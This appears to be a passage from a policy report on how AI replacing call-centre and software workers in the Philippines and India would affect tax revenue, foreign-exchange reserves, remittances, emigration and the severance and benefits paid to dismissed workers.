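When a Philippine company replaces the average agent with software, it saves about ₱493,600 a year in pay and contributions. If the agent finds no other work, the government loses ₱38,500 in income tax and VAT. An ordinary company pays 25% tax on its profits, so the government recovers this loss if about a third of the saving remains as taxable profit. A company on the special rate pays at most 5% of the saving, or ₱24,700, so the government loses money even if the company keeps the whole saving as profit. If the company is on a tax holiday, the government recovers none of the loss.

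India is better placed to recover the lost taxes. An Indian IT firm that replaced the engineer would save about ₹15.2 lakh, and the government would recover the lost taxes if about 44% of the saving remained as taxable profit. Whether that much remains depends on how large a discount clients demand. At IBPAP's figure for revenue per contact-centre worker, a 25% discount would cost a Philippine employer about ₱276,000 a worker, more than half of what it saved by replacing the agent. The employer would have to pay for the AI system out of the rest. If Indian clients demanded a similar share of the saving, the Indian government would probably lose revenue too.

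The annual figures can understate the loss in the first year, because both countries calculate income tax on the whole year's earnings but collect it monthly. If the engineer loses the job halfway through the tax year and earns nothing more that year, the year's income is ₹7.5 lakh, which is below the limit. The government must then refund the ₹48,750 it has already collected, unless severance pay takes the total above the limit. The Philippine agent would be due a refund of about ₱9,300.

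The government also loses tax from other people whose incomes fall as a result. When the Davao agent moves to the factory job, take-home pay falls by about ₱212,000. If other people's incomes fall by half that amount, and the government normally collects 14.5% of income in tax, it loses another ₱15,300. This would raise the total loss by about half, from ₱29,400 in direct income tax and VAT to ₱44,700. The estimate could be too high, because many of the other people affected pay little tax, or too low if a whole district depends on one employer.

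Property tax falls much more slowly. Philippine cities charge it on an official valuation, whether or not a building has tenants. The owner of a Metro Manila office tower worth ₱1 billion, valued for tax at half that amount, owes at most 2% of ₱500 million, or ₱10 million a year. If outsourcing firms leave and the tower loses a fifth of its value, the city loses up to ₱2 million a year, and only after it updates the valuation. The national government could lose more, and sooner, because it taxes the landlord's profit. If the tower stands empty and the landlord loses ₱50 million of rent, that tax could fall by up to ₱12.5 million. Taxes on property make up only about 2% of all Philippine tax revenue, but more than a third of the taxes local governments collect themselves.

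The loss would be serious but not ruinous for the country as a whole. If all 1.89 million workers in IBPAP's count paid what the average agent pays, the sector would contribute about ₱73 billion a year in income tax and VAT, or 1.8% of national tax revenue in 2025. With the official survey's count of 849,058 workers, the total would be only ₱33 billion. Both figures use 2021 pay and exclude knock-on losses and the extra tax from highly paid managers. Social insurance contributions would be about ₱163 billion on IBPAP's count.

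The Philippine government is considering giving up almost as much by choice. Marcos's higher tax-free limit would cost ₱60 billion a year, and relief for small companies another ₱6 billion, according to BusinessWorld's *Tax relief plan to benefit 3M workers* (2026). India has already made a similar choice with its 2025 tax cut, which it estimated would cost about ₹1 trillion a year. If all 5.9 million people in India's technology industry earned ₹15 lakh a year, they would pay about ₹575 billion in income tax. The real sum could be higher or lower, since many earn too little to pay and some earn far more. A government that can afford such tax cuts could probably afford to lose a similar sum to AI, but it may not be able to afford both.

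### The argument over incentives since 2018

In 2018 the Philippine finance secretary, Carlos Dominguez III, wanted to cut back investors' tax breaks to help pay for roads and railways, and outsourcing firms feared losing theirs. *BPO sector more threatened by AI than tax measures*, by Villanueva, reports that Dominguez told journalists AI was the real danger to the industry and that an "inevitable hit" was coming. He said the government owed nobody a tax break, and that the ones it kept should be targeted, time-bound, transparent and of real benefit to Filipinos. He also promised that the reform would not end any of them immediately.

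The TRABAHO bill would have lowered corporate tax and tightened tax incentives. PTV News' *House panel approves second tax reform package* reports that Dakila Cua, who chaired the House committee that approved the bill, said investors outside the cities would get longer tax breaks. The bill would also have set aside ₱5 billion a year for five years to train outsourcing workers, according to PTV News' *TRABAHO bill sets P25-B for IT-BPO*. Congress never passed it, but the CREATE Act adopted many of its ideas in 2021.

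Dominguez was right that the industry could survive a change to its tax breaks. IBPAP's count of workers rose by 30% between 2021 and 2025. His forecast about AI had not come true by then, though he gave no date. CREATE MORE has since made incentives more generous instead of less. The government expected it to cost only ₱981 million in 2026 and ₱1.7 billion in 2027, according to Manila Bulletin (2025).

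Tax breaks for all investors cost much more. Manila Bulletin's *Tax incentives for investors leave gov't ₱147-billion short in 2024* (2026) reports that the board reviewing these tax breaks put the revenue forgone in 2024 at ₱382 billion, up 31% from the year before. The firms that received the tax breaks paid ₱235 billion in tax. Manufacturers received ₱275 billion of the relief and paid ₱53 billion in tax.

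The ₱382 billion overstates what the government could collect by ending the incentives. In the figures programmed for 2022, about four-fifths of the forgone revenue was VAT on imports before refunds, and the government would have had to return much of that to exporters. Some firms would also have invested elsewhere without the incentives, so the government lost no revenue by granting them incentives and gained whatever tax they paid. The board's comparison can't show how many firms would have gone elsewhere.

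The Philippines gives up little revenue through tax incentives for outsourcing firms. The Department of Budget and Management's *2023 Investment Tax Expenditures, by Sector, by Type of Tax Incentives* puts the cost of tax holidays and special rates in the 2022 programme at about ₱4.2 billion for call centres and ₱5.5 billion for other outsourcing and software firms. A second set of estimates in the same document gives a total of about ₱7.7 billion instead of ₱9.7 billion. Even the higher total is less than ₱7,000 a worker, compared with the ₱38,500 that the average agent pays in income tax and VAT. Ending the incentives would therefore replace little of the revenue lost if the industry shrank, and it might lead some firms to leave sooner.

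Schwellnus recommends changing the form of the tax incentives. A tax holiday is worth most to very profitable firms, while a deduction for training or equipment rewards firms for spending money in the country. The government could also make future tax breaks depend on keeping or retraining staff, but a firm whose clients were leaving would have little reason to accept.

### What tax reform could raise

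The Philippines could raise far more from VAT than from outsourcing firms. Schwellnus estimates that the government loses about 3% of GDP, or roughly ₱850 billion at 2025 prices, to VAT exemptions and zero-rating, and about as much again to weak compliance. Recovering less than a tenth of the revenue lost to exemptions and zero-rating would replace all the income tax and VAT that outsourcing workers pay. For comparison, the government expects to collect ₱762 billion from domestic VAT and related sales taxes in 2026, according to BusinessWorld's *PHP 860B eyed from VAT, sales tax in '27* (2026).

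Schwellnus suggests starting with the exemptions for older people, private schools and private health care, which mostly benefit better-off families. The government could then use part of the money for cash payments to poorer families. This would be unpopular. The government also could not collect the full 3%, because that figure includes the zero-rating of exports, and ending it would drive exporters away.

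Collecting more of the tax that people already owe would be less controversial but slower. The tax bureau is testing electronic invoices, and Schwellnus wants it to compare tax returns with records from banks, e-wallets and online shops. These comparisons would also help it tax former agents who turn to freelancing. A lower VAT threshold would bring in more small firms. A business can stay outside VAT until its sales reach about US$50,000 a year, more than 13 times GDP per person. VAT on foreign digital services will add only about 0.1% of GDP.

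Changes to income tax would raise less revenue. Taxing the thirteenth-month payment would bring in about ₱5,100 a year from the average agent. Schwellnus favours taxing bonuses, and taxing dividends and capital gains in the same way, but thinks the tax-free limit is reasonable for now.

The government's current plan, ProGRESS, would raise that limit and make up the lost revenue with taxes on products such as tobacco, on single-use plastics and on luxuries such as private jets. GMA News reports that the finance department expects ₱518.7 billion of new revenue from 2027 to 2030, against ₱326.9 billion of tax relief. The net gain of ₱191.8 billion averages ₱48 billion a year, about two-thirds of what outsourcing workers pay in income tax and VAT. The relief is far more certain than the new revenue, so the plan could lose money if Filipinos smoke less or rich buyers register their jets abroad.

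As of late October 2026, Congress had not yet approved the package (Ayeng, 2026, *ECOP urges Marcos to sign ProGRESS bill*). SunStar's *More take-home pay* (2026) reports that the House bill would raise the tax-free limit from 1 January 2027. The International Monetary Fund has urged the Philippines to rely more on raising revenue to reduce its deficit. It also urged the country to avoid tax amnesties, which could encourage people to wait for the next amnesty instead of paying (Ta-Asan, 2026, *IMF to Philippines*).

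India has less to gain from ending tax breaks for software exporters, because most of these breaks will expire anyway. It could leave the new ₹12 lakh limit unchanged for several years and let inflation erode it, which would raise money slowly and without a vote. India cut many GST rates in September 2025. Its Ministry of Finance hopes higher spending and better compliance will make up for the lower rates, but layoffs among well-paid engineers would reduce that spending. Bengaluru can do little, since Indian cities have few taxes of their own.

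## Whether foreign exchange would run short before tax revenue

The Philippines gets about a fifth of its foreign currency earnings from outsourcing, but outsourcing workers' income tax and VAT come to less than 2% of national tax revenue. A sudden loss of the work would therefore reduce the supply of dollars proportionally much more than tax revenue. The effect on the currency could also come sooner, because the exchange rate can fall as soon as investors expect the loss, while income tax revenue falls only when people lose their jobs. India and the Philippines both hold large reserves, but the 2026 war in the Middle East has already strained their currencies.

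### How service exports pay for imports

A country pays for imports with the foreign currency it earns from exports, investments abroad and remittances. If those receipts fall short, it has to borrow, attract foreign investment or spend its reserves. In 2025 the Philippines imported US$66.7 billion more goods than it exported, according to Daily Guardian's *Philippine BOP swings to deficit in 2025* (2026). Its services surplus, net income from abroad and net transfers (mostly remittances) covered about three-quarters of that gap. The remaining US$16.3 billion, or 3.3% of GDP, was the current account deficit.

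In the table, the Philippine forecasts are the central bank's, from Chan's *Global trade headwinds to widen Philippines BoP and current account deficits* (2026), and the half-year deficit is from Ta-Asan's *Current account gap widens as imports outpace exports* (2026). The Indian flows come from the Reserve Bank of India's *Developments in India's Balance of Payments during the First Quarter* (2026) and IANS's *India's CAD dips to 2 per cent of GDP in July-September quarter* (2026).

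| US$ billion | Philippines, 2025 | Philippines, 2026 | India, April–September 2025 | India, April–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current account | −16.3 | −15.4 (January–June) | −22.6 | −25.4 |
| Services surplus | 13.2 | 13.4 (forecast for the year) | 98.8 | 105.5 |
| Remittances | 35.6 | 36.7 (forecast for the year) | 71.4 | 82.2 |
| Reserves | 110.8 (December) | 98.0 (October) | About 690 (December) | 699.4 (27 November) |

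India's current account deficit for 2025–26 was US$25.2 billion, or 0.6% of GDP, according to Free Press Journal's *India Records USD 7.1 Billion Current Account Surplus In Q4 FY26* (2026). It was small only because services exports paid for so many imported goods. If the services surplus had vanished between April and September 2026, as in Citrini's scenario, the deficit would have been about 7% of GDP instead of 1.4%. Services exports would have to fall by about half to eliminate the surplus.

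If foreign clients cancel contracts in the Philippines, outsourcing firms exchange fewer dollars for pesos to pay wages. Importers still want as many dollars as before, so the peso falls, and fuel and food cost more. A US$90 barrel of oil costs about ₱5,180 at the average exchange rate of 2025 and about ₱5,740 at 63.81 pesos to the dollar, the closing rate on 20 November 2026 reported in 菲律宾商报's *10月外儲降至980億美元 仍可覆蓋3.2倍短期外債* (2026).

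The central bank may then raise interest rates to contain inflation and persuade investors to keep their money in the country, which would make new loans more expensive for families, firms and the government. The weaker peso also makes existing foreign debt more expensive to repay, with each US$1 billion taking ₱63.8 billion of revenue instead of ₱57.5 billion. The treasury recovers a little of this because it charges customs duty and VAT on the peso price of imports, but only if people keep buying them.

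### How many of the dollars stay

Export revenue overstates the foreign exchange a country would lose. The Philippine central bank estimates that outsourcing exports earned US$33.5 billion in 2025. Some of that money left the country as foreign owners' profits and payments for imported equipment, software and cloud computing. The national accounts do not separate these outflows from those of other industries.

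The cost shares in the 2021 official survey imply, roughly, that about three-quarters of the sector's revenue, or US$25 billion a year, stays in the country. This assumes that foreigners receive the firms' whole surplus and that a quarter of the firms' spending other than pay goes on imports.

The people who earn this money also buy imports, and Philippine imports of goods and services equal about a third of GDP. If those people went without imports worth a third of the income they lost, the country's net loss would be about US$17 billion, half of the gross figure. A loss of that size would still have doubled the current account deficit in 2025.

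AI could also reduce the share of export revenue that stays in the country, even if the exports continue. Suppose a Manila firm keeps a US$100 contract by cutting its price to US$75, and pays US$15 of that to an American AI supplier. Its export revenue falls by 25%, but the amount left after paying the supplier falls by 40%, to US$60. A central bank that tracked only export revenue would miss US$15 of the US$40 loss.

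India's IT exports earn roughly US$225 billion a year, according to ThePrint's *An economic 'sagar manthan' beckons* (2026). Indian investors own much of the industry, so India probably keeps more of the profit than the Philippines does. But the big Indian firms also pay many employees in America and Europe in dollars and euros.

### What the war has done to reserves and currencies

The war that began on 28 February 2026 closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised oil prices. This shock differed from a loss of exports, but it put both countries through the same sequence of a weaker currency, higher prices and falling reserves.

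Philippine inflation reached 6.4% in June, according to AMRO (2026). The central bank raised its interest rate twice, by half a percentage point in total, although economic growth had slowed to 2.8% in the first quarter. The bank would face a similar dilemma if AI replaced outsourced work, because higher rates would support the peso but make it harder for dismissed workers to find new jobs.

The peso still fell, and by 20 November a dollar cost 11% more than its 2025 average, and much more than the 58.50 pesos BMI had forecast as the average for 2026. In March the central bank expected its reserves to end the year at US$111 billion. By October they had dropped to US$98 billion, according to Xinhua's *Philippine foreign reserves decline to 98 bln USD in October* (2026). Magsaysay (2026), in *Philippine reserves fall to four-year low of $97.4 billion*, attributes the October fall to the central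 bank's sales of foreign currency and the government's payments to foreign lenders. A lower gold price also reduced the value of the remaining reserves.

Demand for AI hardware helped raise Philippine electronics exports by US$4.2 billion in 2025, while outsourcing exports rose by US$1.5 billion. But Philippine factories mostly assemble, test and package chips, often from imported parts, so a dollar of electronics exports probably leaves less money in the country than a dollar of outsourcing exports. Electronics factories would also need few former call-centre agents.

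The Philippines' reserves of US$98 billion cover 6.1 months of imports and other payments. Economists often treat three months as the minimum, which leaves about US$50 billion to spend. The country's overall payments deficit was US$10.6 billion from January to October. If reserves fell at that pace, they would reach the minimum in about four years. Losing a quarter of outsourcing exports as well would shorten that to about three years, and losing all of them would shorten it to less than two.

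These are upper limits, because foreign investors can sell peso bonds and shares within days. The central bank would probably let the peso fall long before it ran out of dollars. In practice, a shortage of foreign exchange would mean more expensive imports and higher interest rates, which could begin while outsourcing workers were still paying income tax.

India withstood pressure on the rupee in 2026 partly by borrowing from its emigrants. The rupee lost nearly 11% against the dollar in the year to May and fell to a low of 96.84 per dollar on 20 May, according to IntelliNews' *India's depreciating currency a symptom of structural problems for New Delhi* (2026). Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked Indians to save energy, stop buying gold and avoid foreign trips. In June the central bank eased its rules for foreign investors and offered cheap currency swaps, which protect borrowers from exchange-rate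 losses.

Between July and September, Indians living abroad put a net US$122.8 billion into Indian bank accounts, compared with US$2.5 billion a year earlier. Without those deposits, and if nothing else had changed, India's reserves would have fallen by about US$48 billion in the quarter instead of rising by US$75 billion.

Indian banks must repay these deposits when they mature or persuade the savers to renew them, so the reserves overstate India's protection. The reserves stood at US$699.4 billion on 27 November, according to Xinhua's *India's forex reserves fall below 700 bln USD-mark* (2026), enough for about seven months of imports and income payments. Without the deposits that arrived from April to September, they would cover slightly less than six months. India could also lose IT exports while the banks are repaying the deposits.

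### Do markets already price in AI losses?

Raghavendra, an economist at the University of Galway, claims in The India Forum's *India's Economic Problems aren't About Currency or Gold* (2026) that currency markets have already allowed for the damage from AI. If so, the rupee would have less far to fall when the damage came. The argument is mainly about imports rather than lost exports. Raghavendra expects more dollars to leave India each year as its companies depend more on foreign AI models, cloud services and software licences, while domestic firms that cannot match the productivity of AI users fall behind. Raghavendra also points out that the rupee was already falling before the war.

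That timing shows that the war was not the only cause, but it is not evidence for AI in particular. IntelliNews lists AI as one of several causes, arguing that Indian IT firms have lost outsourcing contracts and the country has lost foreign currency because of it. The others include oil, China's large trade surplus with India and foreign investors' sales of Indian shares. IntelliNews attributes the sales to India's high taxes on investors' gains and to the small number of AI and semiconductor companies on its stock market. The second reason also involves AI, but it concerns capital moving to countries that make AI hardware and software, which could happen even if India lost no outsourcing contracts.

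A wider goods deficit and withdrawals by foreign investors in April to June 2026 can explain pressure on the rupee without any fall in services exports. The goods deficit grew by US$17.2 billion from a year earlier, with oil accounting for US$5.4 billion of the increase. Foreign investors withdrew a net US$9.6 billion from shares and bonds, after putting in US$1.6 billion a year earlier. The services surplus grew by US$3.7 billion and exports of computer services rose, according to the Reserve Bank of India, so any loss of outsourcing contracts had not yet reduced India's total earnings from such work.

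Investors also trade on what they expect, so healthy exports today cannot disprove the claim. A better test, which Raghavendra does not make, would compare how the rupee and the currencies of other oil importers that sell few services move on days with important AI news. Foreign investment flows are a weaker test. Foreign investors put a net US$7.1 billion into India in June and July, mainly into debt, according to 5paisa's *RBI Sees Healthy FY27 BoP Surplus After June Measures* (2026). The prospects for outsourcing had not obviously improved, so the central bank's measures and the easing of oil prices seem more likely reasons for the inflow.

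India's finance ministry therefore should not assume that the rupee's fall already reflects the full shock. Mishra's view that markets have priced in too little is no better established, but a budget that allows for a further fall will remain workable whichever view is right.

The ministry may also have to deal with several shocks at once. Gupta (2026), in *India's unfinished reform agenda*, estimates that high oil prices, a poor monsoon and weak world trade could together cut India's growth by 1–1.5 percentage points, not counting any slowdown in IT services.

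### Remittances as a cushion

Filipinos abroad sent US$35.6 billion home through banks in 2025, more than outsourcing exports earned. This was 7.3% of GDP (Daily Tribune, 2026). Other cash and goods brought the total to US$39.6 billion, or about 8%. Foreign owners take no profit from this money, so nearly all of it reaches Filipino households. India received US$82.2 billion in remittances from April to September 2026, about 4.5% of its GDP.

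Remittances can replace lost dollars much more easily than lost taxes. The Philippines does not tax what its overseas workers earn abroad, and families owe no income tax on money that relatives send them. India treats most of its emigrants' wages and family transfers the same way. The Philippine government does collect VAT when families spend the money, at an effective rate of about 5%. The average outsourcing worker generates ₱38,500 a year in income tax and VAT. To generate as much, a family would have to receive and spend about ₱750,000 a year in remittances, nearly twice the worker's take-home pay.

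Remittances have held up well in past recessions. Cash remittances to the Philippines rose by more than 5% in 2009, during the global financial crisis, and fell by less than 1% in 2020, although the pandemic sent hundreds of thousands of workers home. *Are Remittances Insurance?* (Yang and Choi, 2007) helps to explain why. It used changes in rainfall to study what happened when a Philippine family's income fell for reasons outside its control, and found that migrants replaced about 60% of the loss. Families with no relative abroad got no such help, and many dismissed call-centre agents will belong to such families.

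The other study, Yang's *International Migration, Remittances and Household Investment* (2008), used the Asian financial crisis of 1997, when the peso fell by different amounts against the currencies of the countries where Filipinos worked. For each 10% rise in the peso value of a migrant's currency, the family received about 6% more pesos, which means the migrant sent slightly less foreign currency. If people behave the same way now, a weaker peso will help migrants' families more than it helps the central bank.

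Whether remittances would fall along with outsourcing depends on where migrants work and what they do. In 2023 about a third of overseas Filipino workers were in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, and many Filipinos abroad are cleaners, carers, nurses or seafarers. AI threatens these jobs less directly than it threatens call-centre work. India is at greater risk because many Indian migrants in the United States write software, and AI could cut their incomes and those of programmers in India at the same time. A survey by India's central bank for 2023–24 traced about 28% of remittances to the United States and about 38% to the six Gulf monarchies.

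The war in the Gulf has not yet caused the fall in remittances that the International Monetary Fund expected in April, according to BusinessWorld's *IMF downgrades Philippine growth to 4.1%* (2026). The Central Bank of Sri Lanka's *External Sector Performance* (2026) shows that Sri Lanka, which also sends many workers to the Gulf, received 11.5% more in remittances in July than a year earlier. Philippine cash remittances rose 2.8% in the first quarter but only 1.7% in June, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines cash remittances up 1.7% in June* (2026). Remittances to India jumped 29% from April to June, then grew only 3% in the next quarter. Some of that jump may have come from worried workers moving their savings home, which they can do only once.

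A new American tax on remittances has had less effect than its critics feared, probably because it is small. Since 1 January 2026 the United States has charged 1% on transfers abroad paid for with cash, money orders or cashier's cheques. Transfers from American bank accounts and cards are exempt. The Philippine central bank attributes about 40% of cash remittances to the United States, which is an overestimate because banks in other countries often route payments through American ones. Even if all those transfers were taxed, the tax would cost about US$140 million a year, or 0.4% of the country's cash remittances. Congress first considered a rate of 5%, which would have had a much larger effect.

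Steady remittances would soften the shock, but they are unlikely to grow fast enough to offset it. If the Philippines' outsourcing exports fell by a quarter, the country would lose about US$6.3 billion in earnings that now stay there. Remittances would have to rise by 18% to replace that. At the 3% a year that the central bank forecasts, this would take more than five years, and most of that growth would have happened without the shock.

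### Sending more workers abroad

A government could try to raise remittances faster by helping dismissed workers to emigrate. Workers who manage to do so can earn much more. New Zealand once used a lottery to choose which Tongan applicants could move there. McKenzie, Stillman and Gibson's *How Important Is Selection?* (2010) compares the winners with similar applicants who lost, and finds that moving raised the winners' income by 263%. Clemens's *Economics and Emigration* (2011) reviews estimates that abolishing all barriers to migration would raise world output by 50–150%. Those estimates assume that a large share of humanity moves, which no government is proposing, so they are of little use for predicting what an outsourcing country could achieve by 2028.

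Rules on language and qualifications often limit migration more than the main agreement between countries does, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Japan has admitted no more than a few thousand nurses and carers since 2008 under agreements with the Philippines, Indonesia and Vietnam. To qualify, they have to sit Japan's licensing exams in Japanese, and about 7% of the nurses have passed. Germany issued around 200,000 work visas in the first year after it relaxed its language rules and let some workers have their qualifications recognised later.

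If a tenth of Philippine outsourcing workers lost their jobs, about 189,000 people would be looking for work, nearly as many as Germany admitted from the whole world that year. Most would have the wrong skills. An agent who speaks excellent English would still need several years to qualify as a nurse, and would then have to learn German.

Voters in rich countries may also become less welcoming to migrants if AI threatens their own jobs. In September 2025 the United States imposed a US$100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which Indian programmers use more than anyone else. A country that planned to send its laid-off software engineers abroad would be relying on employers in the same countries that had just stopped buying their services. Carers have better prospects, because rich countries are ageing and AI cannot yet do physical tasks such as lifting patients out of bed.

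The Philippine treasury can gain from emigration even though it does not tax the migrant's wages. The Davao agent who moves to a factory pays about ₱9,100 a year in VAT and no income tax. If the agent went abroad instead, the family would pay the same VAT by spending about ₱178,000 (US$2,800) a year in remittances. The social insurance funds would lose ₱40,400 in contributions unless the migrant kept paying them from abroad.

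The country may also lose people it cannot easily replace and the money it spent training them. For several months in 2020, the Philippines banned nurses from leaving, and it then capped departures, because its own hospitals needed them. But the chance to emigrate can encourage more people to train. Abarcar and Theoharides found in *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* that when the United States admitted more Filipino nurses, nursing schools expanded, and the Philippines licensed about nine more nurses for each one who left. However, pass rates fell, and the expansion took years.

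Software followed a similar course in India. Khanna and Morales, in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*, conclude that the prospect of an American visa led more Indians to study computing. Those who never got a visa and those who later came home helped build the IT industry that AI now threatens. Visas for nurses and carers could encourage training in the same way, but people who start a nursing degree in 2027 will not graduate until about 2031.

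## Whether income support and retraining can reach dismissed workers

Most dismissed outsourcing workers will stay in the country and need money within weeks. Both governments can pay poor families and provide some benefits to insured workers who lose their jobs, but neither system suits a call-centre agent or software engineer well. Poverty registers leave out people who recently earned a good salary. Unemployment benefit lasts at most two months for the agent and does not cover the engineer. Severance pay fills part of the gap, but the employer may have just lost its main client and be unable to pay.

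### What a dismissed Filipino agent receives

The Social Security System, or SSS, pays unemployment benefit to members who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Valid reasons include redundancy, closure and the "installation of labor-saving devices", so a worker replaced by AI should qualify. The member needs 36 monthly contributions, at least 12 of them in the last 18 months, and can claim only once every three years.

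The law, as quoted by Alburo Alburo and Associates Law Offices, sets the benefit at half of the member's average monthly salary credit for up to two months. The salary credit is the pay figure that SSS uses to calculate benefits, and it is capped at ₱20,000 for this benefit. An agent earning the average of about ₱33,900 a month would therefore get ₱10,000 a month after dismissal, or about 30% of pay. Government employees do better because their separate insurance fund pays half of their average salary for two to six months, depending on how long they have contributed, according to GMA Network's *Lost your job?*

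Employers owe dismissed workers much more than SSS does. Schwellnus's *Strengthening formal employment and social protection* puts severance at one month's pay for each year of service, after 30 days' notice, when a company dismisses workers because of redundancy or labour-saving devices. A company that cuts staff to prevent losses, which Philippine law calls retrenchment, owes half a month's pay for each year. The minimum in either case is one month's pay.

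Paul Quintos, a professor at the University of the Philippines, warns in People Matters' *Generative AI puts Philippines BPO jobs under pressure* that companies may use AI as an excuse for layoffs caused by weak demand. But employers also have a reason not to blame AI, since a company that can prove losses and call the dismissals retrenchment may halve the separation pay it owes.

Suppose the Davao agent has worked for the same company for exactly three years, earns the sector average and leaves at the end of June after working the notice month. The agent's normal take-home pay is about ₱29,600 a month. The table assumes that the employer pays on time and SSS approves the claim in August.

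| Month | Redundancy or replacement by AI | Retrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| June, last wage | ₱29,600 | ₱29,600 |
| July, final payment from the employer | ₱127,800 | ₱77,000 |
| August, SSS benefit for both months | ₱20,000 | ₱20,000 |
| September onwards | 0 | 0 |
| Total after the last wage | ₱147,800 | ₱97,000 |
| Equivalent in normal take-home pay | 5.0 months | 3.3 months |

The July payment consists of separation pay of ₱101,600 or ₱50,800, half of the year's thirteenth-month pay (₱16,900) and an income tax refund (₱9,300). The employer pays almost all of it. If the company closed without paying, the ₱20,000 from SSS would last about three weeks.

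The agent would keep public health insurance, because PhilHealth no longer makes treatment conditional on contributions. But the agent would lose any private cover that came with the job, and Schwellnus reports that Filipinos still pay over 40% of the country's health spending out of pocket.

### Who gets less than this

Three years with one employer is a long time in an industry where around 40% of workers leave each year. SSS counts contributions from earlier jobs, but separation pay depends on service with the current employer. An agent who changed companies a year ago would get one month's separation pay, and the total would last 2.7 months instead of five. Someone in a first job with 35 contributions would get nothing from SSS.

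Workers suspended on floating status are worse off at first, because they get no pay and SSS does not treat them as unemployed while they wait to return. *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) reports that the outsourcing workers' network BIEN has documented plans to adopt AI that led to such suspensions. If the employer extends the suspension to a year and then dismisses the worker, SSS dates the job loss from the start of the suspension. Claims are due within one year of the job loss, so on a literal reading the worker could miss the deadline before becoming eligible. BIEN lobbied in October 2026 for a bill against floating status.

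Workers want stronger protection against AI in particular. *BPO Workers Threaten National Work Stoppage Over AI Job Displacement Concerns* (Ayeng, 2026) reports plans for a "National Day to Disconnect" to demand fair redeployment. *Tulfo seeks six-month notice, reskilling before AI-related layoffs* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) describes a Senate bill from Erwin Tulfo that would require employers to give six months' notice and attempt reskilling before AI-related layoffs, and to pay more in separation pay.

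The longer notice would give the Davao agent five more months of wages, about ₱148,000 in take-home pay, which is as much as all the payments in the redundancy example combined. An employer that replaces its own agents with AI could afford the longer notice because it will save their wages afterwards. But if the client has bought AI from someone else, the employer has no revenue from which to pay idle staff, and a lawyer could argue that the employer itself had made no AI-related layoff.

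In any country, many companies owe severance just when they are short of cash. Unemployment insurance spreads the cost across employers and years. SSS could afford a larger role in a shock confined to outsourcing. If a tenth of the sector's workers each claimed the full ₱20,000, the bill would be ₱3.8 billion. SSS paid ₱305 billion in pensions and other benefits in 2025, according to the finance department's statement *SSS reserve funds surpass P1 trillion mark*.

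Processing the claims might be harder. A tenth of the workforce is 189,000 people, about 40% more than the number SSS paid in all of 2020. The labour department has to check each dismissal against the employer's report and certify it, in principle within three working days.

### Why poverty programmes miss them

The main Philippine cash transfer, the Pantawid Pamilyang Pilipino Program or 4Ps, pays poor families if their children attend school and have health check-ups. The World Bank's *Building the Filipino Middle Class* (2026) finds that it reduces poverty more per peso than the other transfers studied. But the programme shrank from about 4.4 million families to 3.1 million in 2025. The government planned to add near-poor households in 2026 and reach 3.5 million, though the World Bank thought the oil shock might disrupt this plan.

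The Davao agent's family would not have been on the list. A family of five living on the agent's pay alone would have had about 2.1 times the 2023 poverty line of ₱13,873 a month. The World Bank calls families at that level the "emerging middle class", which means they are not poor but have at least a 10% chance of falling into the group at risk of poverty. If the agent then took the factory job from the earlier example, the family would have about ₱14,800 a month, only 7% above the 2023 line and probably below the line once it is adjusted for three years of inflation.

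The government decides who is eligible using the Community-Based Monitoring System, in effect a census repeated every three years. The World Bank reports that officials cannot update the records between rounds, so a family could live in poverty for years while the register still showed a call-centre salary. Joining 4Ps would replace little of that salary. Under the rates in the 2019 law, a family with two children in primary school and one in junior high gets about ₱2,450 in a school month, or 8% of the agent's old take-home pay.

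Emergency programmes are more flexible. The labour department's TUPAD scheme gives displaced workers community work, often for ten days, at the regional minimum wage. In Davao, where that wage is roughly ₱500 a day, ten days' work pays about ₱5,000. The World Bank counts TUPAD among three programmes that together take up 28% of the 2026 budget for social transfers and leave officials discretion over who gets help. Officials can use that discretion to help dismissed agents quickly, but they can also use it to favour political supporters.

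Another programme, AKAP, tested individual earnings instead of household income. A newly dismissed agent could pass that test at once, but so could a low earner with a rich spouse. The World Bank criticises AKAP for paying better-off households while excluding 4Ps families. Any programme that reacts quickly to one person's lost wage will have some of this problem, because the government learns about a dismissal much sooner than about the rest of the family's income.

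### What India pays

India's four labour codes replaced 29 older laws in November 2025, but they did not create general unemployment insurance. A retrenched worker with at least a year's service gets a month's notice and half a month's average wages for each year worked. The employer must also pay half a month's wages into a new reskilling fund, which passes the money to the worker within 45 days. The worker gets this money in cash and can spend it on things other than training, such as rent. IT companies do not need government permission to retrench staff, as large factories do.

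Some low-paid workers can also claim from the Employees' State Insurance Corporation (ESIC). Emkay Global's *ESIC extends Atal Beemit Vyakti Kalyan Yojana Till June 2027* (2026) reports that the scheme pays half of a worker's wages for up to 90 days, once in a lifetime. A notice in the Gazette of India cut the insured employment required from two years to one, though myScheme's *Atal Beemit Vyakti Kalyan Yojana*, a government information page, still lists two. According to freefincal's *Atal Bimit Vyakti Kalyan Yojana*, ESIC also has an older allowance that can last two years for workers who lose their jobs through retrenchment or closure.

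Most software engineers earn too much to be covered by ESIC, whose wage ceiling the government set at ₹21,000 a month in 2017. Even a ceiling of ₹50,000 would exclude the Bengaluru engineer, who earns ₹1.25 lakh a month. Under rules agreed in October 2025, the engineer can withdraw three-quarters of their provident fund balance at once and the rest after a year without work.

The next table compares the engineer with a call-centre worker on ₹20,000 a month. Both have three years' service, and their employers pay provident fund contributions on only the first ₹15,000 of monthly pay, so each has saved about ₹95,000. Half of the engineer's pay is allowances that do not count as wages under the codes.

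| Month after dismissal | Engineer | Call-centre worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1: retrenchment pay and provident fund | ₹165,300 | ₹101,500 |
| 2: reskilling fund, and first month of ESIC relief for the call-centre worker | ₹31,300 | ₹19,800 |
| 3 and 4: ESIC relief | 0 | ₹9,800 a month |
| 5 onwards | 0 | 0 |
| Total | About ₹197,000 | About ₹141,000 |
| Equivalent in normal take-home pay | 1.7 months | 7.8 months |

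The engineer has far less protection relative to salary, although only the engineer pays income tax. Each worker's total includes ₹71,500 of their own retirement savings.

The engineer may not get even this much. The codes' definition of a "worker" excludes managers and supervisors above a low pay limit, and employers can dispute whether a senior engineer with a small team qualifies. Indian IT unions have also long complained that companies press staff to resign, and those who resign have no right to retrenchment pay. The provident fund withdrawal alone would last the engineer less than three weeks.

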